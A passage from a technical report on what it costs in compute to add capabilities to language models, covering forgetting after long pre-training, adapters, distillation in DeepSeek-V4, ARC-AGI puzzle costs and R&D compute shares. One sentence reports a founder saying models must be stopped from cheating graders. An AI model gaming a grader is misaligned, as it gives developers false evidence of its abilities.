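The first term is the extra damage, because the noise now has one more pattern to distort. The second is the benefit of having learned the pattern. With a width of 100 and a variance of 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 can lower the error by up to 0.8, while a pattern of strength 0.1 raises it by at least 0.01. Longer pre-training adds weaker and weaker patterns, which eventually add more error to the noisy network than they remove.

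Real fine-tuning is not random, and the proof for it needs further assumptions, mainly that the new task differs enough from the old one. The paper also shows that penalizing large changes can delay the damage, but that the model then learns the new task less well.

### Is the number of tokens to blame?

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training. Later OLMo-1B checkpoints had therefore seen more tokens and also trained at a lower learning rate, and either could explain the result.

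Rofin and colleagues argue that the learning rate is a main cause. They repeated the checkpoint comparison on several model families and again found more forgetting in later checkpoints. They also measured how much each checkpoint's predictions changed when they slightly disturbed its parameters. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that trained at a constant learning rate for most of its run, this sensitivity stayed flat until the developers lowered the rate. Then sensitivity and forgetting both rose sharply.

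If they are right, the damage is easier to avoid than it first appeared, because a developer could lower the learning rate less or later and still train on as many tokens. But the evidence is a coincidence in timing, mostly in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers do not claim to have proved a cause. The decay also does not easily explain why longer runs produced more sensitive models in Springer and colleagues' experiments on small models, since they lowered the learning rate to zero in every run.

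*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) gives some independent support. It compares fine-tuning runs that start from the same checkpoint but differ by a small disturbance. Longer pre-training made the runs more alike in small vision models but sometimes made them less alike in language models.

### Bases that learn more slowly

A long-trained base can also be slower to learn something new. Hernandez and colleagues saw an extreme case, called ossification, in their Python experiments. It affected models of about 1 million parameters trained on more than 100 million characters of Python. The models pre-trained on text could not catch up with those trained only on Python, even with ten to a hundred times as much Python as a model of that size can normally use. They compare the pre-trained parameters to a bad starting point from which the model has trouble recovering, but add that better training settings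 might have solved the problem and that large models might behave differently.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured a milder form of this in more than 450 training runs. Some of the runs pre-trained models on web text and then continued on code or mathematics. The final loss on the new data followed

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ × log D₁) + E

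Here D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage, D₂ is the number in the second, and the other letters are positive constants. A larger D₁ lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, but it also brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so adding new data helps less.

The second effect is gradual. Liew and Kato mention 10¹⁷ tokens as an example of where the exponent would reach zero. If so, going from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens of pre-training reduces the exponent by two sevenths. Longer pre-training still gives a lower loss on the new data unless the second stage is very long, in which case the formula predicts that a base with less pre-training will do better. When the researchers looked for this in enlarged models, the differences were too small to separate from chance.

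The slowdown remained even when the second stage started from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell, so the drop in learning rate is not its only cause. The slowdown and forgetting may share a cause, because the long-trained bases had larger gradients, meaning that small changes to their parameters had larger effects on the loss.

### More tokens or more parameters

Springer and colleagues did not find catastrophic overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. By the training formula, training that model on 3 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times the 1.8 × 10²² FLOP needed for the 1-billion-parameter model, which did have the problem. So the amount of compute alone cannot be the cause.

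The number of tokens per parameter may matter more. The usual guideline for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of pre-training compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, but many developers use far more because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

| Model | Pre-training tokens | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Catastrophic overtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2.5 trillion | 1 billion | 2,500 | begins here |
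| OLMo-7B | 3 trillion | 7 billion | 430 | not seen |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 8 billion | 1,900 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 13 billion active, 284 billion in total | 2,500 active, 110 in total | not tested |

If the ratio of tokens to parameters alone determined the turning point, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Two models, one with the problem and one without, are too few to establish such a rule, and it is unclear whether active or total parameters would count in a mixture-of-experts model. According to its own tests, DeepSeek successfully added reasoning to V4-Flash, so a high ratio of tokens to active parameters does not prevent useful additions, though a version with less pre-training might have forgotten less.

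Greater model size, by contrast, seems to help. In the experiments with Python, translation and summarisation, larger models needed less new data, and ossification appeared only in small models. Liew and Kato also found that larger models had a lower loss after the second stage. But size is a separate term in their formula, so we can't tell from it whether size also reduces the slowdown from long pre-training.

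Scaling is therefore more likely to make additions easier when it adds parameters than when it adds many more training tokens for the same number of parameters. Developers of small, cheap models have a reason to add tokens instead of parameters, and their models may be the hardest to extend.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to train in smaller steps. Rofin and colleagues found that models fine-tuned at a lower learning rate forgot less by the time they reached the same training loss. Doubling the size of a step moved the model's internal representations about twice as far from the base model's, but reduced the loss by less than twice as much.

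Suppose that a small step lowers the loss by 1 unit and moves the model by 1 unit, while a step twice as large lowers the loss by 1.5 and moves the model by 2. To lower the loss by 3, the developer can take three small steps, which move the model by 3, or two large ones, which move it by 4. The small steps move the model 25% less but take 50% more compute. That increase is small for a fine-tuning run that uses 0.01% as much compute as its base model, but large for a coding agent whose training takes more compute than its base model did. The lower learning rate may also leave the model worse at the new task, as Springer and colleagues found in some cases. Rofin and colleagues compared training losses and did not test this.

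Another remedy is replay, which mixes old data into the new. One of the methods Liew and Kato tested drew 25% of the second stage from the original web text. At that ratio, keeping the same amount of new data takes a third more tokens and a third more compute. Replay did not remove the slowdown in learning. It may do more than protect old abilities, since *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that it also improves fine-tuning itself. A developer that downloads an open model often can't access the original data and has to find a substitute.

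Developers can also restrict which changes are possible. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves an existing matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new matrix = W + B × A

If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it holds 26.2 million parameters. With a rank of 16, B has 5,120 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 5,120 columns. Together they hold

2 × 5,120 × 16 = 163,840 parameters

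which is 0.6% of the original. A rank of 256 would bring the share to 10%.

As with other modules on a frozen base, training the adapter saves only about a third of the compute. The main saving is in memory, because the training algorithm stores its working values only for the adapter. Running the model doesn't have to take extra compute, because the developer can add B × A to W once, which gives a matrix of the original size.

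The restriction limits both what the adapter can learn and what it can damage. Rofin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this trade-off, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. The trade-off is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' advice to train a small module only when examples are few.

A developer can also remove an adapter and get the base model back unchanged. Abilities stored in separate adapters do not interfere with one another. But a task that needs several abilities at once, such as writing a program from a photographed diagram, requires a single model that has them all.

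### Ten specialists combined in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek trained specialists separately and then combined their abilities in one model. It used this method for both versions of V4, the small V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. As *DeepSeek-V4* describes it, the procedure has three steps:

1. For each field, such as mathematics, programming, work with tools or following instructions, DeepSeek fine-tunes a separate copy of the base on examples from that field.
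2. It trains each copy further with reinforcement learning, using GRPO and rewards suited to the field. Where a program cannot check the answer, the model grades attempts against a written list of criteria, and RL trains it as a grader too.
3. It trains one final model, the student, to match the specialists, which act as its teachers. There are more than ten of them.

The last step is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and a teacher model calculates its own next-token prediction at each point. R1's small students instead learned from finished answers that the teacher had written. On-policy distillation corrects the student's own mistakes and gives feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives a single score for the whole answer.

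The training loss adds up the student's distance from each teacher:

loss = Σ_i w_i × D(student, teacher i)

The weight w_i reflects the importance of the field. The distance D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ_v p(v) × ln(p(v) ÷ q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability that the student gives to token v, and q(v) is the teacher's. If the student gives two possible tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the distance is 0.51. The distance is zero when their probabilities match. DeepSeek calculates the sum over its full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Earlier projects usually estimated it from the one token the student had generated, which takes less computation but makes training less stable.

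Distillation replaced a stage in which DeepSeek had trained V3.2 on all fields together with RL. DeepSeek says distillation avoids the performance loss common with such mixed training and with averaging several models' parameters, but its account of the method includes no experiment comparing the three methods. Researchers have since begun to examine distillation's weak points. *Train4Merge* (2026) examines whether RL or fine-tuning produces better teachers for distillation, and *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) studies how well the combined abilities carry over to new tasks.

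DeepSeek's account of post-training gives no FLOP or GPU-hours for the specialists or for combining them, but the formulas allow a rough estimate per token. If the teachers are as large as the student and one teacher scores each answer, each token takes 2N FLOP for the student to generate, 2N for the teacher to score and 6N for the student to train on. The total is 10N, slightly more than the 8N of ordinary RL. For V4-Pro, 100 billion such tokens would take 4.9 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.5% of its pre-training compute. If ten teachers scored every token, the total would rise to 28N per token, or 1.4% of pre-training compute. The number of tokens is a guess, and the estimate leaves out attention, which takes a lot of compute in long answers.

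DeepSeek also made some additions before pre-training ended. It had added sparse attention to V3.1 after pre-training, but for V4 it lengthened the context in stages and switched on sparse attention during pre-training, before it had a finished model to damage. It also added records of agents at work in a late stage of pre-training.

### Does the tenth capability cost more than the first?

If a developer fine-tunes one model ten times in a row, the tenth addition can damage the nine earlier ones as well as the base model's abilities. To protect them by replay, the developer has to include some old data for each. The new data for the tenth addition may cost no more than the new data for the first, but the amount of old data to replay grows with every addition.

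Separate specialists avoid part of this problem. The tenth specialist starts from the same base as the first, so training it costs no more because of the other nine. The cost of combining them does grow. Let S be the compute for one specialist and M the compute for distilling one field. If the developer adds one capability at a time and each time distils all fields again from the base, then

first addition = S + M

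tenth addition = S + 10M

all ten together = 10S + 55M

If the developer trains all ten specialists first and distils once, the total is 10S + 10M. Distilling several additions together therefore saves compute, though users get the first ones later.

If we guess 100 billion tokens for ten fields, M is about 0.05% of pre-training compute. If each specialist takes 0.2% to 0.5%, the share estimated for R1-Zero, the tenth addition would take roughly two to three times as much compute as the first, but still only about 1% of the compute used for the base. For coding agents on the scale of Composer 2.5, S is so large that the compute used for combining hardly matters.

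This calculation treats the ten capabilities as unrelated. A later capability can take less compute if earlier ones support it, as when Moonshot's text-only fine-tuning helped Kimi K2.5 count objects in pictures. It can take more if the capabilities compete, as languages often did in Longpre and colleagues' experiments. Springer and colleagues, Rofin and colleagues, and Liew and Kato all tested one addition or extension at a time, so their results don't show how quickly the damage accumulates over ten.

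## What an added capability costs to run

Developers combine specialist models into one only once, but every answer the combined model writes costs money. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of roughly five to ten a year on several benchmarks. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model has risen because its answers use more tokens.

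### ARC-AGI-1, from $27 a puzzle to 52 cents

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find these puzzles easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, try a preview of its reasoning model o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results with 6 attempts at each puzzle and with 1,024. The table compares these results with those of later models.

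| Model | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

The o3 costs are estimates because OpenAI never sold the preview. ARC Prize multiplied the token count by another model's price, and it has changed that price twice. Willison quotes the first estimate for a larger set of 400 public puzzles, $6,677, which works out to about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the much higher prices of OpenAI's o1-pro. Sherwood News reports that this raised the estimate for 1,024 attempts at a puzzle from about $3,400 to as much as $30,000, and Data Phoenix gives about $200 for the cheaper setting. In December 2025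 ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the figures in the table.

Comparisons from 2025 can therefore overstate the fall in cost. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) compares Gemini 3 Pro's cost of $0.49 with $200 for the o3 preview at the same score, a 400-fold difference. At the revised price, the difference is 54-fold.

The choice of o3 setting matters even more. The cost fell by a factor of about 8,800 from o3 with 1,024 attempts to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that o3 setting was extremely wasteful, using 170 times as much compute as 6 attempts to gain 12 points. From o3 with 6 attempts to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost fell about 50-fold while the score rose by 22 points. Even this smaller drop took the cost from well above the roughly $5 a puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people to well below it.

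### Fewer attempts, cheaper tokens and a better model

The cost of a puzzle is the number of tokens times the price per token. With 6 attempts, o3 used 335,000 tokens per puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro cost $12 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, so $0.49 paid for at most 41,000 tokens. The 54-fold fall in cost therefore combines about 8 times fewer tokens with a price per token 6.7 times lower.

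Willison quotes ARC Prize's calculation that GPT-5.2 Pro was about 390 times cheaper than o3 with 1,024 attempts. GPT-5.2 Pro's output cost $168 per million tokens, more than twice the price assumed for o3, so the whole saving came from using fewer tokens, at most 69,000 compared with o3's 57 million.

Shorter reasoning explains little of the savings. A single o3 attempt took about 56,000 tokens in either setting. *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* (Tom's Guide, 2025) quotes an estimate that this equals 137 pages. The later models used about as many tokens as a single o3 attempt and cost less mainly because they didn't need repeated attempts, although OpenAI may do extra work when running its Pro models that is included in the price but not in the token count.

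Cheaper chips also account for only a small part of the fall in price per token. Epoch AI estimates that chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, which would lower the price per token by a factor of about 1.4 over the 11 months between o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. The remaining factor of almost 5 could come from a smaller model, more efficient software, a lower profit margin or ARC Prize's choice of price for o3. Public data do not separate these causes.

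The step from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro is easier to interpret. Google charged the same price for both models, as *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports, and the cost per puzzle hardly changed, yet the error rate fell from 25% to 2% within a few months. The remaining explanations are a better model or training aimed at this kind of puzzle.

Developers may have trained their models for the test. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize never tested a version without that training. High scores on ARC-AGI-1 have also become a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive tasks instead of grid pairs. The newer test is also much harder, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone trained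 for the older one.

### Why reasoning and agent work use more compute

Reasoning adds tokens to each answer, repeated attempts multiply them, and agents add a long context.

The table uses the 100-billion-parameter model from the first worked example, which has 80 layers and a width of 10,000. Each token takes 2N FLOP plus the attention term. The costs assume an H100 chip that rents for $2.35 an hour and runs at 10% of its rated speed, because generation is inefficient.

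| Use | Tokens | FLOP | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 500 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | $0.0007 |
| Reasoned answer | 10,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | $0.014 |
| 16 reasoned attempts | 160,000 | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | $0.22 |
| Agent working through a long record | 125,000 | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | $0.24 |

The agent processes fewer tokens than the 16 attempts but uses more compute, because attention adds 50% to its compute at an average context of 62,500 tokens. The example also assumes that the service stores its calculations for earlier text. Without this storage, an agent working in 100 equal steps would reprocess the whole record at each step, and so process about 50 times as many tokens.

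Customers can pay more per task even when the price per token stays the same. On Artificial Analysis's (2026) benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.58 per task, about 40% more than its predecessor, although both had the same token prices. The newer model scored 3 points higher, but it wrote 30% more tokens per task and took more turns in agent work.

### Why estimates of the price trend disagree

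Published estimates of how fast AI prices fall range from less than a factor of 2 to a factor of several hundred per year, and they measure different things.

The fastest estimated price declines come from tracking the lowest price per token at which any model reaches a fixed benchmark score. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford report that found the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark score.

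In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7 on competition mathematics. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, from 2.4 to 11.5 and from 5.3 to 25.9. For software engineering, the benchmark closest to agent work, the estimate is 4.7, but it is based on only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

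Zhu estimates that the list price of a given capability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The estimate covers the whole market, including models that were never the cheapest. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. The decline came from new models that offered more for about the same price, mostly in 2025, and Zhu's price index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

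| Study | What it follows | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues, cited by Zhu | cheapest token price at a fixed score | falls 9 to 900 times |
| Emberson and Roodman, cited by Zhu | cheapest way to reach a fixed score, including token use | falls about 13 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | falls 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | list price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | falls about 1.7 times |
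| *The Price of Progress* | cost of running the best model of the day | rises 3 to 18 times |

Token use explains part of the disagreement. If the price per token falls tenfold but a task needs twice as many tokens, the cost of the task falls only fivefold. The period studied also matters, because the per-token studies include the early years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The rate of decline also varies with the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

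Benchmarks may be unreliable for this purpose. Six of the nine that Zhu could test behaved differently for newer models, possibly because their questions had leaked into training data. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the calculation it reduced the annual fall from 59% to 32%. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI makes a similar criticism of its own per-token trend and adds that the trend does not account for reasoning models.

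None of this establishes how the market price of a completed task has changed. Zhu concluded in the first version of the paper, from August 2026, that this price had stopped falling, but withdrew the claim in the November version. Zhu had token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and applied them to every earlier month, so the data could not show any change in how many tokens a model used. All the resulting estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall in price.

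The last row of the table is consistent with the others. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much as before. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA-Diamond constant, scores improved only about half as fast.

### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

Ord argued in 2025 that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer answers, and that developers who add reasoning therefore commit themselves or their customers to higher running costs. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model from Anthropic, with the late-2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base. The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on hard mathematics problems. When both models wrote answers of the same length, the estimated difference was only 6 points. The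 other 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. On science questions, the gains were 9 points at equal length and 15 from longer reasoning. On competition mathematics, they were 4 and 45.

This comparison covers only one pair of models and depends on a guess about the base model. It also can't separate the effects of training and inference, because RL taught the model to make good use of the extra tokens. Still, it shows that most of the improvement was available only to users who paid for longer answers.

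Ord also argued that further RL gives poor returns. In OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Because the slope for RL is about half as steep, RL compute would need to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from inference.

Epoch AI accepts that longer outputs bring much of the benefit, but doubts that the higher cost lasts. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates the general decline at very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

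Several changes contribute to that trend, including better chips, more efficient software and more concise reasoning. Distillation links the trend to compute scaling, because it needs a large model as the teacher. Epoch AI expects the trend to have limits, since a very small model may never become a capable agent, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

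Epoch AI objects that OpenAI's chart of RL's returns has few points and that OpenAI removed the numbers from its compute axes. In another study, a better RL method raised scores more than twice as much as GRPO for the same proportional increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale. Ord found later OpenAI models broadly consistent with his estimate, but the factor of 10,000 is still a rough reading of one company's early results.

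The two arguments about running cost are compatible, because Ord describes what a capability costs when it first appears and Epoch AI describes what it costs a year or two later. Suppose the best model costs $10 per task. Even at the slow end of the rise that Gundlach and colleagues measured, someone who always needs the best model would pay $30 per task a year later, while someone who had waited for this year's result would pay $1 to $2.

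### Training more once or paying more per use

Whether better training is worth more than extra inference on each question depends on how often people will use the capability:

uses to break even = extra one-off cost ÷ saving per use

Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model can solve a certain kind of problem if it makes 16 attempts and a program picks the correct one. Each problem then costs 22 cents. If training can make a single attempt just as reliable, the cost falls to 1.4 cents, a saving of about 20 cents. Pre-training this model cost $13 million at the same rental price. The table gives the break-even point for four kinds of training, assuming each achieves that result and treating the earlier cost shares as shares of chip-hours.

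| Training | One-off cost | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 0.01% of pre-training | $1,300 | 6,400 |
| RL at R1's share, 5.5% | $720,000 | 3.5 million |
| Further training at Composer 2.5's share, about 570% | $74 million | 370 million |
| A new base with seven times the pre-training compute | $78 million | 430 million |

The last row uses a rule of thumb from Ord that a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pre-training compute. By that rule, 16 times the inference compute is equivalent to seven times the pre-training compute. The new base model is larger, so one attempt costs 3.6 cents and the saving is 18 cents per use. Across the full range Ord cites, the break-even point is between about 200 million and 1.2 billion uses.

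A research group with 10,000 problems would gain only from the fine-tuning. A company that handles a million such problems a day would recover the cost of the RL run in four days and of the Composer-sized run in a year.

Two considerations favour paying per use. If developers reserve the extra attempts for the one question in 20 that needs them, the average saving falls to 1 cent and every break-even point in the first three rows rises 20-fold. The saving also shrinks as inference becomes cheaper. If inference prices fall fivefold a year and use stays constant, all future savings total only 0.62 of a year's savings at today's prices (1 ÷ ln 5). The RL run would then need at least 5.7 million uses a year to pay for itself.

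Epoch AI points out that the earlier model could not have completed some tasks however much inference it used. For those tasks, the developer has to pay for the training first, and users still pay for the long answers.

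## The cases compared, with the costs that training figures leave out

Adding a capability can take no training compute, as with a better prompt, or nearly six times the base model's pre-training compute, as with Cursor's Composer 2.5. The table compares the eight cases. "Unknown" marks what neither developers nor outside researchers have established.

| Capability | Base model | One-off cost share | Effect on running cost | Did a larger base help? | Quality of evidence |
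|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | OpenAI text models, at most about a hundredth the size of GPT-3 | 0.004% for one pass over 1 million characters | None | Yes, with less data and less compute | Controlled experiments on small models, with scarce data |
| Vision | Several language models | 0.04% to 39% for attached modules; about 105% for Kimi K2.5, including text | Extra tokens or layers for each image | Higher scores from the same module; effect on compute unknown | Published procedures, mostly estimated shares |
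| Tools, prompts and scaffolds | GPT-J, GPT-3, PaLM and others | None to about 10% | 1 to 200 times | Yes, very small models gain little | Survey of other papers, many lower bounds |
| Long context and sparse attention | DeepSeek-V3 | 4.5% to 23% for context; 6% to 48% for sparse attention | Long contexts raise it; sparse attention cuts it 6 to 7 times for output at 128K tokens | Unknown | One figure in reported GPU-hours, the others estimated |
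| Reasoning | DeepSeek-V3 | 5.5% | Much longer answers | Yes, with smaller gains above 32 billion parameters | Reported GPU-hours, separate experiments on size |
| Coding agents | An unnamed model for Composer 1 and 1.5, Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2 and 2.5 | about 5% for Composer 1 (estimate), rising to about 570% for Composer 2.5 | Sessions of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens | Unknown; more pre-training on code helped | Company statements, unit unclear |
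| Many specialisms in one model | DeepSeek-V4 | Unknown | None from combining them | Unknown | No published compute; forgetting tested on small models |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Probably GPT-4o, for OpenAI's o3 | Unknown | $27 to $4,560 a puzzle, later about $0.50 | Unknown | Measured tokens, assumed prices |

The shares for long context and reasoning are measured in GPU-hours and most of the others in FLOP, while Cursor does not specify the unit. R1-Zero's training took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as V3's pre-training but probably less than 0.5% as many FLOP, so the choice of unit alone may explain a tenfold difference between two rows.

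Researchers have shown that a larger base model can reach the same result with less compute in programming, some other language tasks and reasoning. Nobody has published such a test for coding agents, the most expensive addition. OpenAI's history suggests that developers can add a great deal without a larger base model. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) of the consultancy SemiAnalysis say that GPT-4o is the base of o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attribute 18 months of improvement to post-training alone. They do not show how they know this.

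### Why the cost shares differ so much

Three variables explain much of the difference in cost between the cases: how close the new task is to what the base model has already learned, whether a program can check the answers, and how far the developer pushes performance. Each has an important exception.

A base model that has trained on something similar needs less new data. Including code in other languages made pre-training 3.5 times as valuable for learning Python, and extending V3's context was quick because the model could already look things up in shorter texts. LLaVA is an exception. Images are very unlike text, yet adding vision took only about 0.04% of the base model's compute, because the developers started from a trained image encoder and just had to connect it to the language model. The amount of new training needed depends on what the model still has to learn after a developer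 has combined all the trained parts it can get, and someone else has often paid to train those parts.

Automatic checking lets a developer use reinforcement learning instead of collecting worked examples, but it does not necessarily keep the cost down. Coding agents are the most expensive addition, even though tests can grade a program. A reliable checker makes more training worthwhile, so developers with a good one may well spend more. Tests are also a weaker check than the known answer to a mathematics problem. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and startups that build training tasks. One researcher pointed out that many solutions pass a project's tests but only some are well designed, and a startup founder said it takes many revisions to stop models from cheating a grader.

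Cursor's models are the clearest evidence that more ambitious goals increase the compute used. The share rose from an estimated 5% for Composer 1 to about 570% for Composer 2.5, which had a different base, as the company pursued higher scores. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Alibaba's Qwen team was using around 5% of its pre-training compute on post-training, and that Google used less than 5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro before its launch. But a developer can also use more compute without getting a better result. Flamingo's share was about twenty times BLIP-2's, yet it scored almost 9 points lower on VQAv2. Methods also differ in how much training they need. GLM-5's developers converted their model to sparse attention with a 47th of the tokens that DeepSeek used. Differences in method can therefore be mistaken for differences in ambition, and only a comparison at a fixed score would separate them.

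### Research compute outside the final run

Most of the cost shares cover only the training that produced a released model. A company also runs small experiments, generates data, tests ideas that fail and trains models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research and development compute went to final runs.

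| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched that spending to models released about one quarter later, because research precedes a release by several months. For most models they converted an estimate of training FLOP into dollars:

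cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. The article assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, then repeats the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values to obtain a range of estimates. For reinforcement learning (RL), it gives utilisation as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The same RL run costs two to five times as much with the appendix's range as with the main text's.

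MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), although that calculation still includes Hailuo research in the total. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its R&D figure covers rented computing but not hardware it owns.

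The OpenAI estimate uses press reports of $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8%. The cost of those runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Using all the low values gives a cost of $130 million, and using all the high values gives $1.2 billion. Epoch AI had no figure for the reasoning training of o1 and o3, so it assumed 1% to 30% of the base models' compute.

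All three shares are measured in money. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently, with more waiting and more failed jobs. The OpenAI estimate is also getting old. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, several times its entire compute spending in 2024.

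Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the company's 2026 stock-market filing that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute in the first half of the year went to training, research and internal use. The filing does not separate training from research, and none of these sources gives a separate figure for failed runs.

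### How far R1's cost share could move

DeepSeek has not disclosed how much research compute it used to develop R1, so the following figures for R1 are illustrative. They assume that R1's published training made up the same fraction of its research compute as final runs did at each of the three companies.

| Assumed fraction in the published training | R1 including experiments | Share of V3's final pre-training run |
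|---|---|---|
| 100%, as published | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% |
| 22.6%, as at MiniMax | 650,000 GPU-hours | 24% |
| 12.3%, as at Z.ai | 1.2 million GPU-hours | 45% |
| 9.6%, as at OpenAI | 1.5 million GPU-hours | 57% |

V3 also needed experiments, so this comparison overstates R1's relative cost. If the same fraction applies to both models, the share returns to 5.5%. If V3 had MiniMax's fraction and R1 had OpenAI's, the share would be 13%, and swapping the fractions would make it 2.3%. Leaving out experiments makes an addition look much cheaper in absolute terms, but it understates the addition's relative cost only if the addition took proportionally more experimentation than the base.

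A developer that copies a published method should need fewer experiments, so Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger fraction of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai does not clearly fit, since its fraction is close to OpenAI's. For a later developer with access to R1's recipe, the published 5.5% is probably a better guide than 57%.

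### Tasks, environments and people

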